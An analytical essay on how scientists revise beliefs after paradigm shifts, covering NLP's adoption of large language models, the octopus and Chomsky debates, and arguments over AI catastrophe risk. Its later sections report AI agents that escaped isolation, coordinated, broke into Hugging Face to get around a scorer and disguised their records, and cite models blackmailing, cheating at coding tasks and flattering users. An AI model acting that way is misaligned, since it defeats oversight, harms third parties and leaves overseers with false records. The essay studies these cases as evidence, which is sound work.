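A weakness of this explanation is that most of a theory's record is public, so a younger researcher can read it too. Age should matter only if experience provides evidence that the literature leaves out. It plausibly does for failed rival theories, since people rarely write their histories. If nine out of ten much-praised new theories fail, someone who doubts all of them will be right nine times out of ten. But studies of resistance usually look at theories that won, such as evolution and plate tectonics, so they leave out most of the cases in which the doubter was right.

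The explanations predict different changes in a person's beliefs over time. Someone with a high prior should become less confident in the old theory after each contrary result, even while she still favours it. Someone who only wants to keep using her skills may change her mind and carry on with the same work. If a scientist's confidence does not fall however many independent contrary results come in, a high prior can explain this only if she was practically certain from the start. Data on ages and publications cannot separate these cases, but a researcher can often tell which one applies to her.

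### Checking oneself for inertia

An older researcher who doubts a new theory should trust her first reaction less once she learns that people in her position tend to resist new theories. If 95% of such people would doubt the theory if it were false, and 80% would doubt it even if it were true, her doubt has a likelihood ratio of only about 0.84. That makes it very weak evidence against the theory, so she has a reason to look at the arguments again, but not yet a reason to accept the theory. A student's enthusiasm may be just as uninformative, particularly if he has never learned any other method.

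After AlexNet won, the vision researcher who had spent ten years designing features by hand could have checked her judgment in several ways. She could have asked how she would have reacted if hand-designed features had beaten neural networks by ten percentage points. If she would have called that decisive, she should not have dismissed the actual result as a quirk of one competition. She could also have checked her citations to see whether she had read any recent work on neural networks, or asked someone who knew how to train a network to try one on her data.

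If a researcher raised her credence from 0.1 to 0.4 but kept working on features because she was about to retire, she had nothing to correct. If she stayed at 0.1, she needed a specific reason, such as the doubt some of Malik's colleagues had about detecting objects. She lost that reason once R-CNN's results resolved the doubt.

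## How language researchers responded to large language models

Several groups asked language researchers directly about their beliefs, some while the field was still changing. Their answers are better evidence than publications, which do not show whether a scientist changed her beliefs when she changed her work.

Natural language processing, or NLP, is the branch of computer science that deals with human language. *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning* traces it to early work on machine translation, including a demonstration in 1954. Until about 2018, researchers usually built a separate system for each task, such as translating a text or deciding whether a film review was favourable. Many systems worked in stages drawn from linguistics. A program might label words as nouns or verbs, then work out the sentence's structure, and then attempt the task.

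In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a neural network that uses the surrounding words to interpret each word. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) gives the example of "hot dog", which has different meanings in a sentence about water and one about mustard. In 2018 Google's BERT and OpenAI's first GPT broke records on many language tasks. Both first learned general patterns from a large amount of text, a step called pretraining, so researchers could then adapt one model to many uses. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was more than 100 times as large as its predecessor, and people could give it a new task in a few lines of ordinary English. ChatGPT made such a model available to the public in November 2022.

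### Changed beliefs and changed work

Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers about these years, and some had changed their beliefs. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, set out to show his group that GPT-3 had only memorised its answers. He tried several times with logic questions he expected it to fail, then had to admit that it was "much more than a party trick". The result was hard for him to dismiss because he had chosen the test himself.

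Sam Bowman, then at New York University, had changed his mind earlier. While checking results submitted to a popular benchmark, he noticed that more and more of the gains came from scaling up old or simple ideas. Most people assumed at the time that transformers would need new breakthroughs to improve much on BERT.

Others changed their work without changing their view of language. Anna Rogers, a young researcher when BERT came out, worked on it because everyone else did. She still does not think large language models were a paradigm shift, because researchers had been training models on large amounts of text to help with other tasks since about 2013. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania realised that with GPT-3 he could probably reproduce in a month what had taken a doctoral student five years. A student halfway through such a thesis had good reason to change topics, even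 if she thought GPT-3 understood nothing.

A few people narrowed a claim but kept it. Ray Mooney of the University of Texas still thinks the transformer is the wrong model of how to process language, but says he had not realised that a wrong model could do amazing things with enough data. He no longer holds his prediction about how well such a model would perform, but he still thinks it is the wrong explanation of language processing. That position is reasonable if he can say what the better model would explain. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, gave up less and calls the field's enormous move towards chatbots a dead end.

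Some researchers left NLP, but for opposite reasons, so their leaving is weak evidence of what they had come to believe. Julian Michael, a doctoral student when BERT appeared, now works on AI alignment (trying to make AI systems act as their makers intend) and says that NLP has to some extent become irrelevant. Bowman joined the AI company Anthropic. By contrast, one researcher in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) described linguists who had left NLP because the focus on machine learning alienated them.

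These are memories, some of them several years old, from people a magazine chose to interview. Potts may remember being more surprised than he was.

### What pushed people towards the new methods

Gururaja and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers for about an hour each between November 2022 and May 2023, so ChatGPT came out just as the interviews were starting. About two-thirds of the interviewees worked in universities. Many described a cycle that had repeated every few years. After an important paper, people rush to apply its method to every task they can find. Once the easy results run out, they look for the method's flaws and try alternatives, until another breakthrough starts the cycle again. One interviewee compared the rush after BERT with the one in computer vision after AlexNet.

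Most of the language researchers had a low opinion of the work people do during a rush to new methods, but they had done it themselves. It was likely to succeed and attracted citations, and some had used it early in their careers as a hedge against riskier projects. Several also said that reviewers penalize papers that depart from current methods.

Older interviewees remembered a larger shift, when statistical methods displaced hand-written rules. Before that, the community was small enough for everyone to know one another, and people judged a program by watching a demonstration. Its main American funder, the defence research agency DARPA, asked for few results. Benchmarks spread in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and the agency began to demand better scores every year. Some interviewees blamed this for depriving ideas of support if they did not score well immediately, including neural networks.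 Others were grateful because the scores had shown that some elegant techniques did not work.

Software pushed researchers in the same direction. They once wrote most of their own programs, and one recalled spending about 90% of the time rebuilding other people's. Now they download shared tools and pretrained models, which saves months but means that any method without such tools takes comparatively more work. In 2021, 46.7% of papers in the field's main archive cited BERT. That figure doesn't measure how many researchers thought BERT was the right approach to language, since many had practical reasons to use it and some cited it without using it.

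Gururaja and colleagues spoke only to people with at least three publications, most of whom were at Western institutions. They therefore heard about researchers who gave up on the field only from those who stayed.

Philip Resnik, a computational linguist at the University of Maryland, thinks the incentives have since become dangerous. In July 2026 he told the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) that the field was suffering a "success catastrophe". In his summary, published in Language Log's *Phil Resnik's ACL keynote*, he argues that the field eventually turned back from earlier fashions but cannot do so this time, because power is concentrated and everyone has converged on methods that need enormous resources. Mark Liberman, who posted the summary, prefers to compare the field to migrating herds. He says that communities shrink almost to nothing and grow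 again, and that the next fashion is always visible somewhere at the margins.

The history of neural networks supports Liberman. The field's growth may help too. Yue Zhang, another speaker listed by ACL (2026), says the association is more than 30 times as large as it was two decades ago, so if only one member in 30 worked on something else, that group would be about as large as the whole field was then. But they would still need funding and fair reviewers, and Resnik's worry about this matches what Gururaja's interviewees said.

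### What the field believed, and what it thought it believed

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed language researchers for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* in May and June 2022, two years after GPT-3 and a few months before ChatGPT. Respondents said whether they agreed with each of 32 contested statements, then guessed how many of their colleagues would agree. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, the analysis included the 327 who had written at least two recent papers for the ACL's conferences and journals. They were about 5% of all researchers who had published that many there.

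| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| A model trained only on text could in some real sense understand language | 51% | 49% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| NLP should draw more on fields such as cognitive science | 82% | 53% |

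The researchers thought that almost half their colleagues believed in scaling, when about one in six did. Half also agreed that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, far more than they had guessed on average. A researcher who deferred to the apparent consensus would have moved towards a view that few of her peers held. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion had given a false impression. Their own sample has a similar weakness, since 37% of respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter and 58% were in the United States, compared with 35% of ACL members.

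The survey shows a weaker division in the field at this time than the split into two sides that several people described to Quanta. Respondents who thought a text-only model could understand language were less likely to think linguistic structure was necessary, but the correlation was only −0.38. The pattern of answers that best separated scaling enthusiasts from sceptics accounted for about 12% of the variation. Apart from the most outspoken, most people apparently held a mixture of views.

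The 83% who rejected the statement about scaling may still be right, because the statement was extreme and later models improved through new training methods as well as size. The half who expected to need explicit linguistic structure should have become less confident, because chatbots now translate, summarise and answer questions without it, although the statement required only that such structure be necessary for some important problem. In 2022, 61% also thought that at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 would probably owe something specific to the past 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science, a prediction that will be easier to check.

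*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 303 researchers from NLP and neighbouring fields, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 29% agreed that current systems based on language models were intelligent, and about 40% thought that future systems of a similar kind would be. But only about a third said that current systems lacked understanding, which Højer and colleagues interpret as a change from 2022, when opinion was evenly split.

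The two surveys are weak evidence that anyone changed their mind. The 2022 question was whether a text-only model could ever understand language, while respondents to the later survey ticked the abilities they thought current systems lacked. An unticked box does not mean much, since 47% did not tick "embodiment" even though ChatGPT has no body. The two samples also came from different mixtures of fields.

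In the 2025 survey, about 56% of students and 48% of postdoctoral researchers called current systems intelligent, compared with 23% of senior researchers. This looks like Planck's principle, but the survey questioned each person only once. The senior researchers may have become less sceptical since 2020, or they may use "intelligent" more strictly. Højer and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups' views on future systems.

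The surveys of 2026 are no larger than the earlier ones. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports the views of 155 researchers on the problem that people paid to supply human answers may be getting them from a language model. It reports that other recent surveys of the field had 135 to 327 respondents, and warns that some of its own findings may already have shifted. Opinions about the models of 2024 are even more likely to have shifted.

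### The octopus and the coconut catapult

One dispute about these models was precise enough to check against later events. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on form (text without anything it refers to) cannot learn meaning. They asked readers to imagine two people on separate islands exchanging messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and eventually starts answering one of the islanders itself. It has never seen a coconut or anything else on land. Bender and Koller thought its replies might pass for the other islander's for a while, but that it would give itself away when asked for something like instructions for building a coconut catapult.

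Bender told Quanta that Koller had proposed the paper, saying that peer-reviewed research would end her long argument on Twitter. The argument continued, and Michael wrote a paper-length reply, *To Dissect an Octopus*. He had Bender read a draft so she could correct his misunderstandings of her position.

Part of Bender and Koller's argument is true by definition. They define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) calls the proof "straightforward and convincing" under some common definitions of meaning but not others. If meaning requires contact with the world, a system trained only on text has not learned it, and nothing the system writes could refute this.

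The catapult example is different because it is a prediction about behaviour. GPT-3, which had learned only by predicting text, became available within weeks of the paper and did much better than the story suggested. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist now at Stanford, judged about two-thirds of the common-sense knowledge she got from it to be good, compared with almost none from GPT-2. Chatbots today will readily explain how to build a coconut catapult.

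Defenders of the argument have two fair replies. The octopus overheard only two people, whereas the models were trained on much of the web, which contains plenty of instructions for building catapults. Chatbots since ChatGPT have also been trained on people's ratings of their answers, and many on images, and *The Dangers of Underclaiming* had already noted that the argument makes no strong prediction about models with such extra training. These replies weaken the test, but they do not justify keeping the expectation that practical questions would soon expose a model trained on text. Anyone who still expects this should say in advance which question would expose one.

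Another response is to drop the prediction. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the islanders might never catch the octopus, but its messages still mean nothing to it. Suppose a linguist in 2020 had a credence of 0.8 that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone. Suppose she also thought good answers to unfamiliar practical questions had a probability of 0.1 if she was right and 0.5 if she was wrong. Good answers should then lower her odds from 4:1 to 0.8:1, a credence of 0.44. If she instead thought an octopus without understanding could answer just as well as one with it, her credence should stay at 0.8. But she could then no longer cite a model's silly mistakes as evidence that it does not understand, because on her view its answers are not evidence either way.

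Researchers still disagree about what meaning is and whether language models capture it. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the answer depends on the theory of meaning one starts from. The philosopher Gottlob Frege distinguished a word's reference, the thing it picks out, from its sense, roughly the way it presents that thing. A model might capture some of a word's sense without its reference. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) defends a theory on which a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, which would explain how people can understand "unicorn" without having met one. On that theory, researchers can't tell from a model's training data whether it captures meaning. They have to look at how its internal states relate to one another.

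*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the numbers a text model uses to represent words can be matched to those an image model uses, accurately enough to find the right visual concept from the text alone. This is good evidence that text carries a lot of information about how the visible world is organised. It will not persuade someone who thinks a word must also have the right causal connection to its object, an objection that *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) takes seriously. For example, a drawing can match the coast of an island the artist has never heard of, but it is not obvious that this makes it a map of that island.

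Later models refuted most of the forecast but not the definition, and they gave people with other theories of meaning something new to study.

### Whether language models refute Chomsky

Linguists had a similar argument about human beings. Noam Chomsky has long held that children hear too little speech to learn grammar from it alone, and must be born with much of its structure. In 2023 the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi, who had co-written *Meaning without reference*, published "Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language". He argued that the models produce fluent, grammatical sentences after general-purpose training on text, with no built-in rules of grammar, an approach Chomsky's tradition had considered hopeless.

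Roni Katzir replied that year, as did Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz. They objected that the models learn from far more language than any child. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion words and parts of words, some 3,000 times the roughly 100 million words that a ten-year-old has heard by a common estimate. They also argued that a successful model is not a theory, because it can produce English without explaining why human languages share the patterns they do. Katzir added that a model's probabilities do not distinguish ungrammatical sentences from merely unlikely ones.

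Piantadosi's evidence is stronger against some of Chomsky's claims than others. It counts heavily against the claim that no learner could acquire grammar from examples without starting with grammatical rules. It counts much less against the claim that children need such a start, because the models learned from far more language than children hear. Since 2023 the BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to train models on at most 100 million words, and the best entries have done well at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Even complete success would show only that children could learn a language without innate grammar, not that they do.

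Chomsky and two co-authors made a more testable argument in the *New York Times* in 2023, writing that such programs learn real languages and languages no human could learn with equal ease, and so reveal nothing about human language. Julie Kallini, one of the students Quanta interviewed, tested the claim about ease of learning with Potts and others in 2024. They trained small models on English and on distorted versions of it, including one that put the marker for a verb's ending exactly four words after the verb. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the distorted versions. In 2025 Imry Ziv and colleagues tried more languages and more distortions, and found that in most cases a model learned the real and the distorted language about equally easily. Because these results conflict, linguists who had been sure of either answer should now be less sure.

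Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who had worked with Kallini on that study, published "How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models" in 2025. They reject both the view that linguists can learn nothing from the models and the view that the models make linguistic theory unnecessary. They treat models as subjects for experiments and as a demonstration that a system can learn grammar from use, as a matter of degree and without fixed rules. Both men study language models professionally, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but it fits the evidence better than Piantadosi's title does. It also leaves research for linguists who believe in innate grammar. They can no longer argue that statistical learning is incapable of acquiring grammar, but they can train models on what a child hears and find out which constructions the models still get wrong.

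## Whether arguments about AI risk made before large language models still hold

Like Chomsky's argument about children, the best-known argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe is older than large language models. Much of it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. When chatbots turned out to be mostly helpful, people began to ask whether Yudkowsky and his colleagues should worry less.

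### The older argument

The argument has three premises:

1. A very capable AI system will pursue some goal and choose the actions that best achieve it.
2. The goal its makers want is hard to specify, and hard to instil in the system even after they have specified it.
3. Most other goals would lead to disaster if a very capable system pursued them.

The argument for the third premise is that a system can achieve nearly any goal more easily if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. If all three premises are true, a very capable system will probably be disastrous unless its makers have first solved both parts of the problem described in the second premise.

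*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) collects many of the passages in which MIRI's researchers explained the second premise. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, a man wishes for his mother to be out of a burning building, and the machine that grants the wish throws her out of it. The man also wanted her alive and unhurt, but he had not said so. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares, who now runs MIRI, used the scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. Both stories illustrate that people care about more things than a short instruction can cover.

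None of this depends on neural networks, let alone networks trained on text. One defender of MIRI searched Arbital, a website that hosts much of Yudkowsky's work on the subject, and found two results for "deep learning" and five pages of results for "utility function", a formula that scores every possible outcome.

Well before ChatGPT, MIRI's researchers wrote that a system might understand what people want and still not act on it. Their 2017 research agenda compares such a system to humans, who know that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway.

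### What GPT-4 showed about human values

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. It gave sensible answers to moral questions and usually did what people meant when they asked it to do something. Barnett argued that this should make MIRI's researchers somewhat more optimistic. He said they had expected two difficulties, one in writing down a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, and the other in making a system pursue the outcomes that the function rates highly. He thought GPT-4 had nearly removed the first, because anyone can describe an outcome to it and read its judgement. He was not accusing them of having thought that AI would fail to understand human values, which is a different matter because a system might understand values without revealing its judgements.

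Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that the case for AI risk had never depended on AI being bad at language, because a machine that could hold a good conversation would still need the right goals. Soares pointed to his 2016 paper on value learning, where he wrote in the summary that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". Barnett had quoted the same paper for the opposite purpose, citing its statement that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Both quotations are accurate, and together they support both Barnett's view that MIRI had expected two difficulties and Soares's view that he had never thought understanding would be enough.

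How much GPT-4 should matter depends on how the difficulty divides between specifying a good goal and instilling it. Suppose the makers of an advanced system have a 50% chance of specifying a good goal and, if they do, a 10% chance of instilling it. Their chance of success is 5%. If GPT-4 raises the chance of specifying a good goal to 90%, their chance of success rises only to 9%. If the chance of instilling the goal had been 50%, the same increase would have raised their chance of success from 25% to 45%. Soares says that choosing something worth aiming at is less than a fifth of the problem, so his view is close to the first case.

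One reader of the exchange thought that the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant what people say when asked what they value or what they would do in some situation. MIRI's researchers meant what people would come to value after long reflection, with ideas and arguments that nobody has had yet. GPT-4 and a random passer-by can both supply the first kind but not the second. Soares similarly wrote that the hard part is finding a goal that would still be good if a far more powerful system pursued it as hard as it could, rather than recognising that a woman in labour needs an ambulance.

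This explains much of the confusion, but Barnett had a good reply. Yudkowsky had advised people to start with a system for limited tasks, such as curing cancer without killing patients. Such a system needs little more than ordinary judgement, yet he had written that even starting this way might only reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". GPT-4 was progress on at least part of that smaller problem.

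Barnett also asked Soares to name something people can do that models would still be unable to do by 2028. Soares answered that a model trained only on texts from before 1990 would not come up with the indirect methods researchers have since proposed for telling a superintelligent machine what to value. Someone could test this prediction, but Soares said that it bears only tangentially on the ability in question.

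### Comparing the views with what people wrote beforehand

By Bayes' rule, GPT-4's behaviour should change a researcher's confidence in either view only if that behaviour was more probable under one view than the other. It is hard to tell how probable each side would have thought it before seeing it.

Soares remembers one advance prediction. In late 2021 or early 2022, people from OpenAI, or possibly Anthropic, suggested testing whether language models had trouble with ethical questions, and he predicted that these would be no harder for a model than other questions. Nobody seems to have recorded the conversation. Another reader pointed out that GPT-3 had been available since 2020, while Barnett was asking how people should have changed their minds since about 2007. The recollection is some evidence that GPT-4 did not surprise Soares, but it doesn't show what he would have said ten years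 earlier. The old texts are better evidence of that than anyone's memory, including that of the people who wrote them.

The answer in those texts differs for each part of GPT-4's behaviour. MIRI's researchers had written that a very capable system would be able to work out what people want. GPT-4's knowledge of ordinary morality was therefore about as probable on their view as on Barnett's, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and this knowledge is little evidence for either view over the other.

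In 2010, someone remarked to Yudkowsky that controlling the earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and he replied that he would try to remember the line. Bensinger accepts that he and Yudkowsky did not foresee AI reaching GPT-4's level in language before it could match people in science, and that this changed some of their models of AI. The order matters because a system that understands people but cannot yet overpower them may help its makers prepare for one that can.

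GPT-4 not only knew what its users meant but also acted on it. Nobody in the exchange produced a written estimate from MIRI of how probable this was for a system of that ability. Suppose a researcher has a credence of 0.8 that advanced AI will be very hard to make safe, and thinks GPT-4's helpfulness had a probability of 0.5 if she is right and 0.9 if she is wrong. Her credence should fall to 0.69. A reader who had learned the argument from the story of the broom might honestly have said 0.2 instead of 0.5, and that reader's credence should fall from 0.8 to 0.47. Someone who now says 0.9 in place of 0.5 can stay at 0.8, but Mayo criticized Dorling's work for this freedom to choose numbers afterwards.

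Barnett later admitted that he had written carelessly and restated his point more simply. He said that around 2015 many people worried that an AI system would follow a slightly wrong instruction to its literal extreme, and that language models mostly don't do this. On this narrower point he was right about the chatbots of the time. Anyone whose concern depended on this kind of literalism should have become less concerned in 2023. There was less reason for people to change their views if they were concerned about the difficulty of instilling goals in an AI system.

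### Whether present systems are evidence about future ones

*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, an essay from the same debate, gives a stronger reason for not changing one's mind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system about as capable as a person in all areas. The older argument concerns systems that model the world and plan towards their aims as people do. The essay argues that if language models show no sign of hidden planning, they are not yet that kind of system, so their good behaviour is almost no evidence about AGI. On this view, the limits that make language models safe also keep them from doing revolutionary science, so a company that removes those limits to make such work possible would also remove the safety.

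A critic replied by imagining that people feared an alien invasion, and that scientists caught an animal from the aliens' planet that was as clever as a chimpanzee and got it to follow instructions and summarise novels. The critic thought this would surely be some comfort. The author answered that a tribe can raise a stray puppy from a neighbouring civilisation without learning whether the civilisation plans to wipe the tribe out. But the critic was reassured less by the animal's friendliness than by people's ability to steer it without it developing hidden aims. Language models might have needed such aims to be useful at all, and apparently they did not. The critic put the strength of this evidence at only 1.5 or 2 to 1 in favour of AI being able to greatly speed up science without dangerous aims, and asked when someone who had not yet begun to revise their views would start.

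Anyone who dismisses helpful chatbots as evidence because present systems are irrelevant must also dismiss harmful ones. Nothing people observe before it is too late could then support the older argument. The claim that the octopus could answer equally well with or without understanding has the same problem, since its answers could not be evidence for either.

But good and bad behaviour need not count equally. Suppose the probability of a serious incident in a given year is 0.3 if future systems will be dangerous and 0.1 if they will not. An incident then triples the odds of danger, while a year without one multiplies them by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. It would take four or five years without an incident to cancel out one incident, but each of those years should still lower the odds. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, complains that some people revise their views sharply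 after failures but not at all after successes.

### How much of the concern rests on deep learning

In a 2025 discussion, Barnett described someone who could have reached a 5% probability of catastrophe in the nineteenth century by abstract reasoning, and who moved to 95% after seeing modern deep learning. He said that most of this person's concern rests on deep learning rather than on the abstract argument. The change moves the odds from 1:19 to 19:1, so the evidence from deep learning would have to be 361 times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Someone who has changed their estimate that much should be able to say what the evidence is.

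A defender of MIRI objected that deep learning may mainly have changed when people expect AGI. Suppose a researcher always thought AGI had a 96% chance of causing catastrophe, but only a 5% chance of arriving this century. Her probability of catastrophe this century was about 5%. If progress in deep learning leads her to raise the chance of arrival to 99%, her probability of catastrophe this century rises to 95%, although she thinks AGI is no more dangerous than before. Barnett answered that people had always had reason to expect AGI eventually, so an earlier date raises the overall probability of catastrophe only if the method that brings AGI sooner is also riskier.

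Some of MIRI's supporters do think deep learning is riskier. They argue that making AI safe requires a theory of how to put human values into a form that a machine can pursue, and that deep learning is on course to produce very capable systems without one. When an interviewer from Clearer Thinking asked Soares whether superhuman AI would kill everyone, he limited his answer to AI built with "anything remotely like modern methods", so Barnett's question is a fair one to put to him. But the pessimism is older than ChatGPT. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that in April 2022 a co-founder of MIRI announced a new strategy of "death with dignity", ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, and wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve the problem.

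### The 2025 book and its critics

Yudkowsky and Soares extended their earlier case to language models in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that training does not give a system the aims its makers intend. They compare it to evolution, which selected people for having offspring but left them with a taste for ice cream. Similarly, training selects a network for useful answers and may leave it with strange drives that only happen to produce such answers. They expect a system powerful enough to act on those drives in new circumstances to kill everyone as a side effect.

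The book's online appendix lists six kinds of behaviour as support, including models resorting to blackmail in tests, models cheating at programming tasks, and chatbots flattering users or feeding their delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares write that these cases look just like what a theory of alien drives predicts.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, disagree with nearly all of this. They have a stake in the answer, since they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They think blackmail, cheating and flattery are distinctly human faults, and rare given that millions of people use chatbots every day. They also reject the comparison with evolution, because natural selection can change only genes, whereas training adjusts every weight in a network directly, as learning adjusts the connections in a brain. Learning can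 shape values predictably; for example, a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will come to condemn it too.

The point about training is good, and it weakens the analogy that much of the book depends on. The point about human faults is less convincing, because a system with human faults and far more power than humans have could still be very dangerous.

Barnett and colleagues mainly object that the theory makes no predictions about present systems. Under the theory, a model that misbehaves shows its alien drives, and a friendly model does so because its makers trained it to seem friendly. They compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings biscuits to the office plans to poison everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a system too weak to defeat people would be unlikely to try, so they would expect it to be friendly. But the more they rely on that answer,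 the less they can infer about a chatbot's drives from its flattery.

Up to 2025, models mostly followed instructions and occasionally did something alarming. Suppose a researcher starts with equal credence in three views: that training produces alien drives, that training is imperfect but engineers can correct it, and that making AI behave well is easy. If this record had a probability of 0.3 under the first view, 0.5 under the second and 0.05 under the third, she should end with credences of 0.35, 0.59 and 0.06. The six cases are good evidence against the idea that the problem is easy, which is partly what Yudkowsky and Soares claim for them, but with these numbers they barely support the view that training produces alien drives.

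The first two views differ on how much chance people will have to correct mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers get one try, because they will have tested their methods only on systems too weak to take over, and those methods must work the first time on a system that can. Barnett and colleagues expect a long intermediate period in which AI systems are powerful but people can still find and fix problems. They compare this stage to Microsoft, which they say is too powerful for anyone simply to switch off but could not conquer the world. If they are right, each generation of systems is good evidence about the next.

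Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that AI systems with alien motives might still be reliable enough in the situations that matter, much as image classifiers are useful although they make mistakes no person would. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that this could work, but shares their alarm at having to try it.

### The agents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These agents are language models that can use software tools and work through long tasks by themselves. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of three people who spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

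In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra wrote that she had expected a few agents to have escaped separately to look for answers to their test. In fact, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Most were looking for information about the automatic scorer so they could get around it. Some gave up their own chance of success to help the others, and some worked to disguise the record of what they had done. She wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

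The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, had reacted more calmly in July. His *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* stressed that OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, and that the system was "just trying to cheat on a test" and had formed no goal of its own. He still called the incident a wake-up call. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who objected to the word "rogue". In her view, OpenAI had assigned the task, and people were mistaking a faulty reward function (the rule that scores a system's behaviour during training) for autonomy.

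Marcus and Khlaaf wrote before METR had published its findings, but the disagreement about language continued afterwards. A popular account described the agents as a series of secret civilisations. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, endorsed the neuroscientist Anil Seth's complaint about it, though Seth agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things. A researcher can accept this criticism and still count the incident as evidence, because the older argument requires only that a system behave in ways that pursue an aim, whatever the system is like inside.

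Khlaaf's explanation is close to the older argument. A system that pursues a badly chosen score by means nobody wanted resembles the broom in *Fantasia*. Barnett wrote in 2023 that he did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at tasks like the broom's. The incident counts against that forecast. It also supports MIRI's old distinction between knowing what people want and doing it, since models of this generation could presumably have explained why breaking into another company is wrong.

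The attack also fits part of what MIRI's critics believe. Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking, getting a high score in a way the makers did not intend, among the most plausible future risks. People noticed the attack and investigated it, which is how these critics expect AI to become safer. But they had also described systems as becoming steadily more controllable, and this failure was far more serious than the earlier ones. The author who thought language models irrelevant to AGI has an even stronger reason to revise that view, because the agents did much of the planning and concealment that such models were supposed to be incapable of, though the author did allow that added machinery could turn a language model into something more dangerous.

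The incident is weaker evidence for the book's particular theory. Agents might have tried to deceive the scorer whether they wanted a high score or had alien drives. Their willingness to sacrifice their own results for the group is harder to explain by a simple wish for a high score, but such behaviour is familiar from stories of human teamwork, and networks trained on those stories might have learned it.

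Finding the cause of the behaviour would do more to show which view is right. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to ask whether they can trace such misbehaviour to particular training runs, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. If engineers find the cause, remove it and see the behaviour disappear in new situations as well, that would support the view that training is correctable, while repeated returns of the behaviour in other forms would support the pessimists.

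### If another paradigm comes

All this evidence comes from one kind of system, and a different kind may replace it. In 2018 a participant in a workshop on AI safety warned of a "paradigmatic gap" between the systems researchers were studying and the ones they feared. The participant's example was New York in the 1890s, which had more than 100,000 horses and a serious problem with their manure. A sensible planner would have looked for better ways to remove it. Then cars replaced the horses and brought exhaust fumes and drunk drivers, which no planner had been working on. Even for dangers that horses and cars shared, such as collisions, the remedies had little in common, because devices such as airbags could not be used on horses.

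The essay lists other features of machine learning that might become obsolete, including training by small adjustments to weights and the practice of training a system first and using it afterwards. Its author thought most of them would be obsolete within decades. The warning applies to safety work that depends on such details. Colleagues objected that some work would remain useful, and the author agreed about the most philosophical part, which includes MIRI's argument. That argument still applies to language models because it assumes so little about how anyone would build the system, but this also makes it hard to test with them.

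People who think that language models cannot become AGI often conclude that AGI is far off. Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) disputes this with a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law, on which something that has lasted for a given time will probably last about as long again. If the latest breakthrough is a years old, a common version of the rule gives:

probability of another within t years = t / (a + t)

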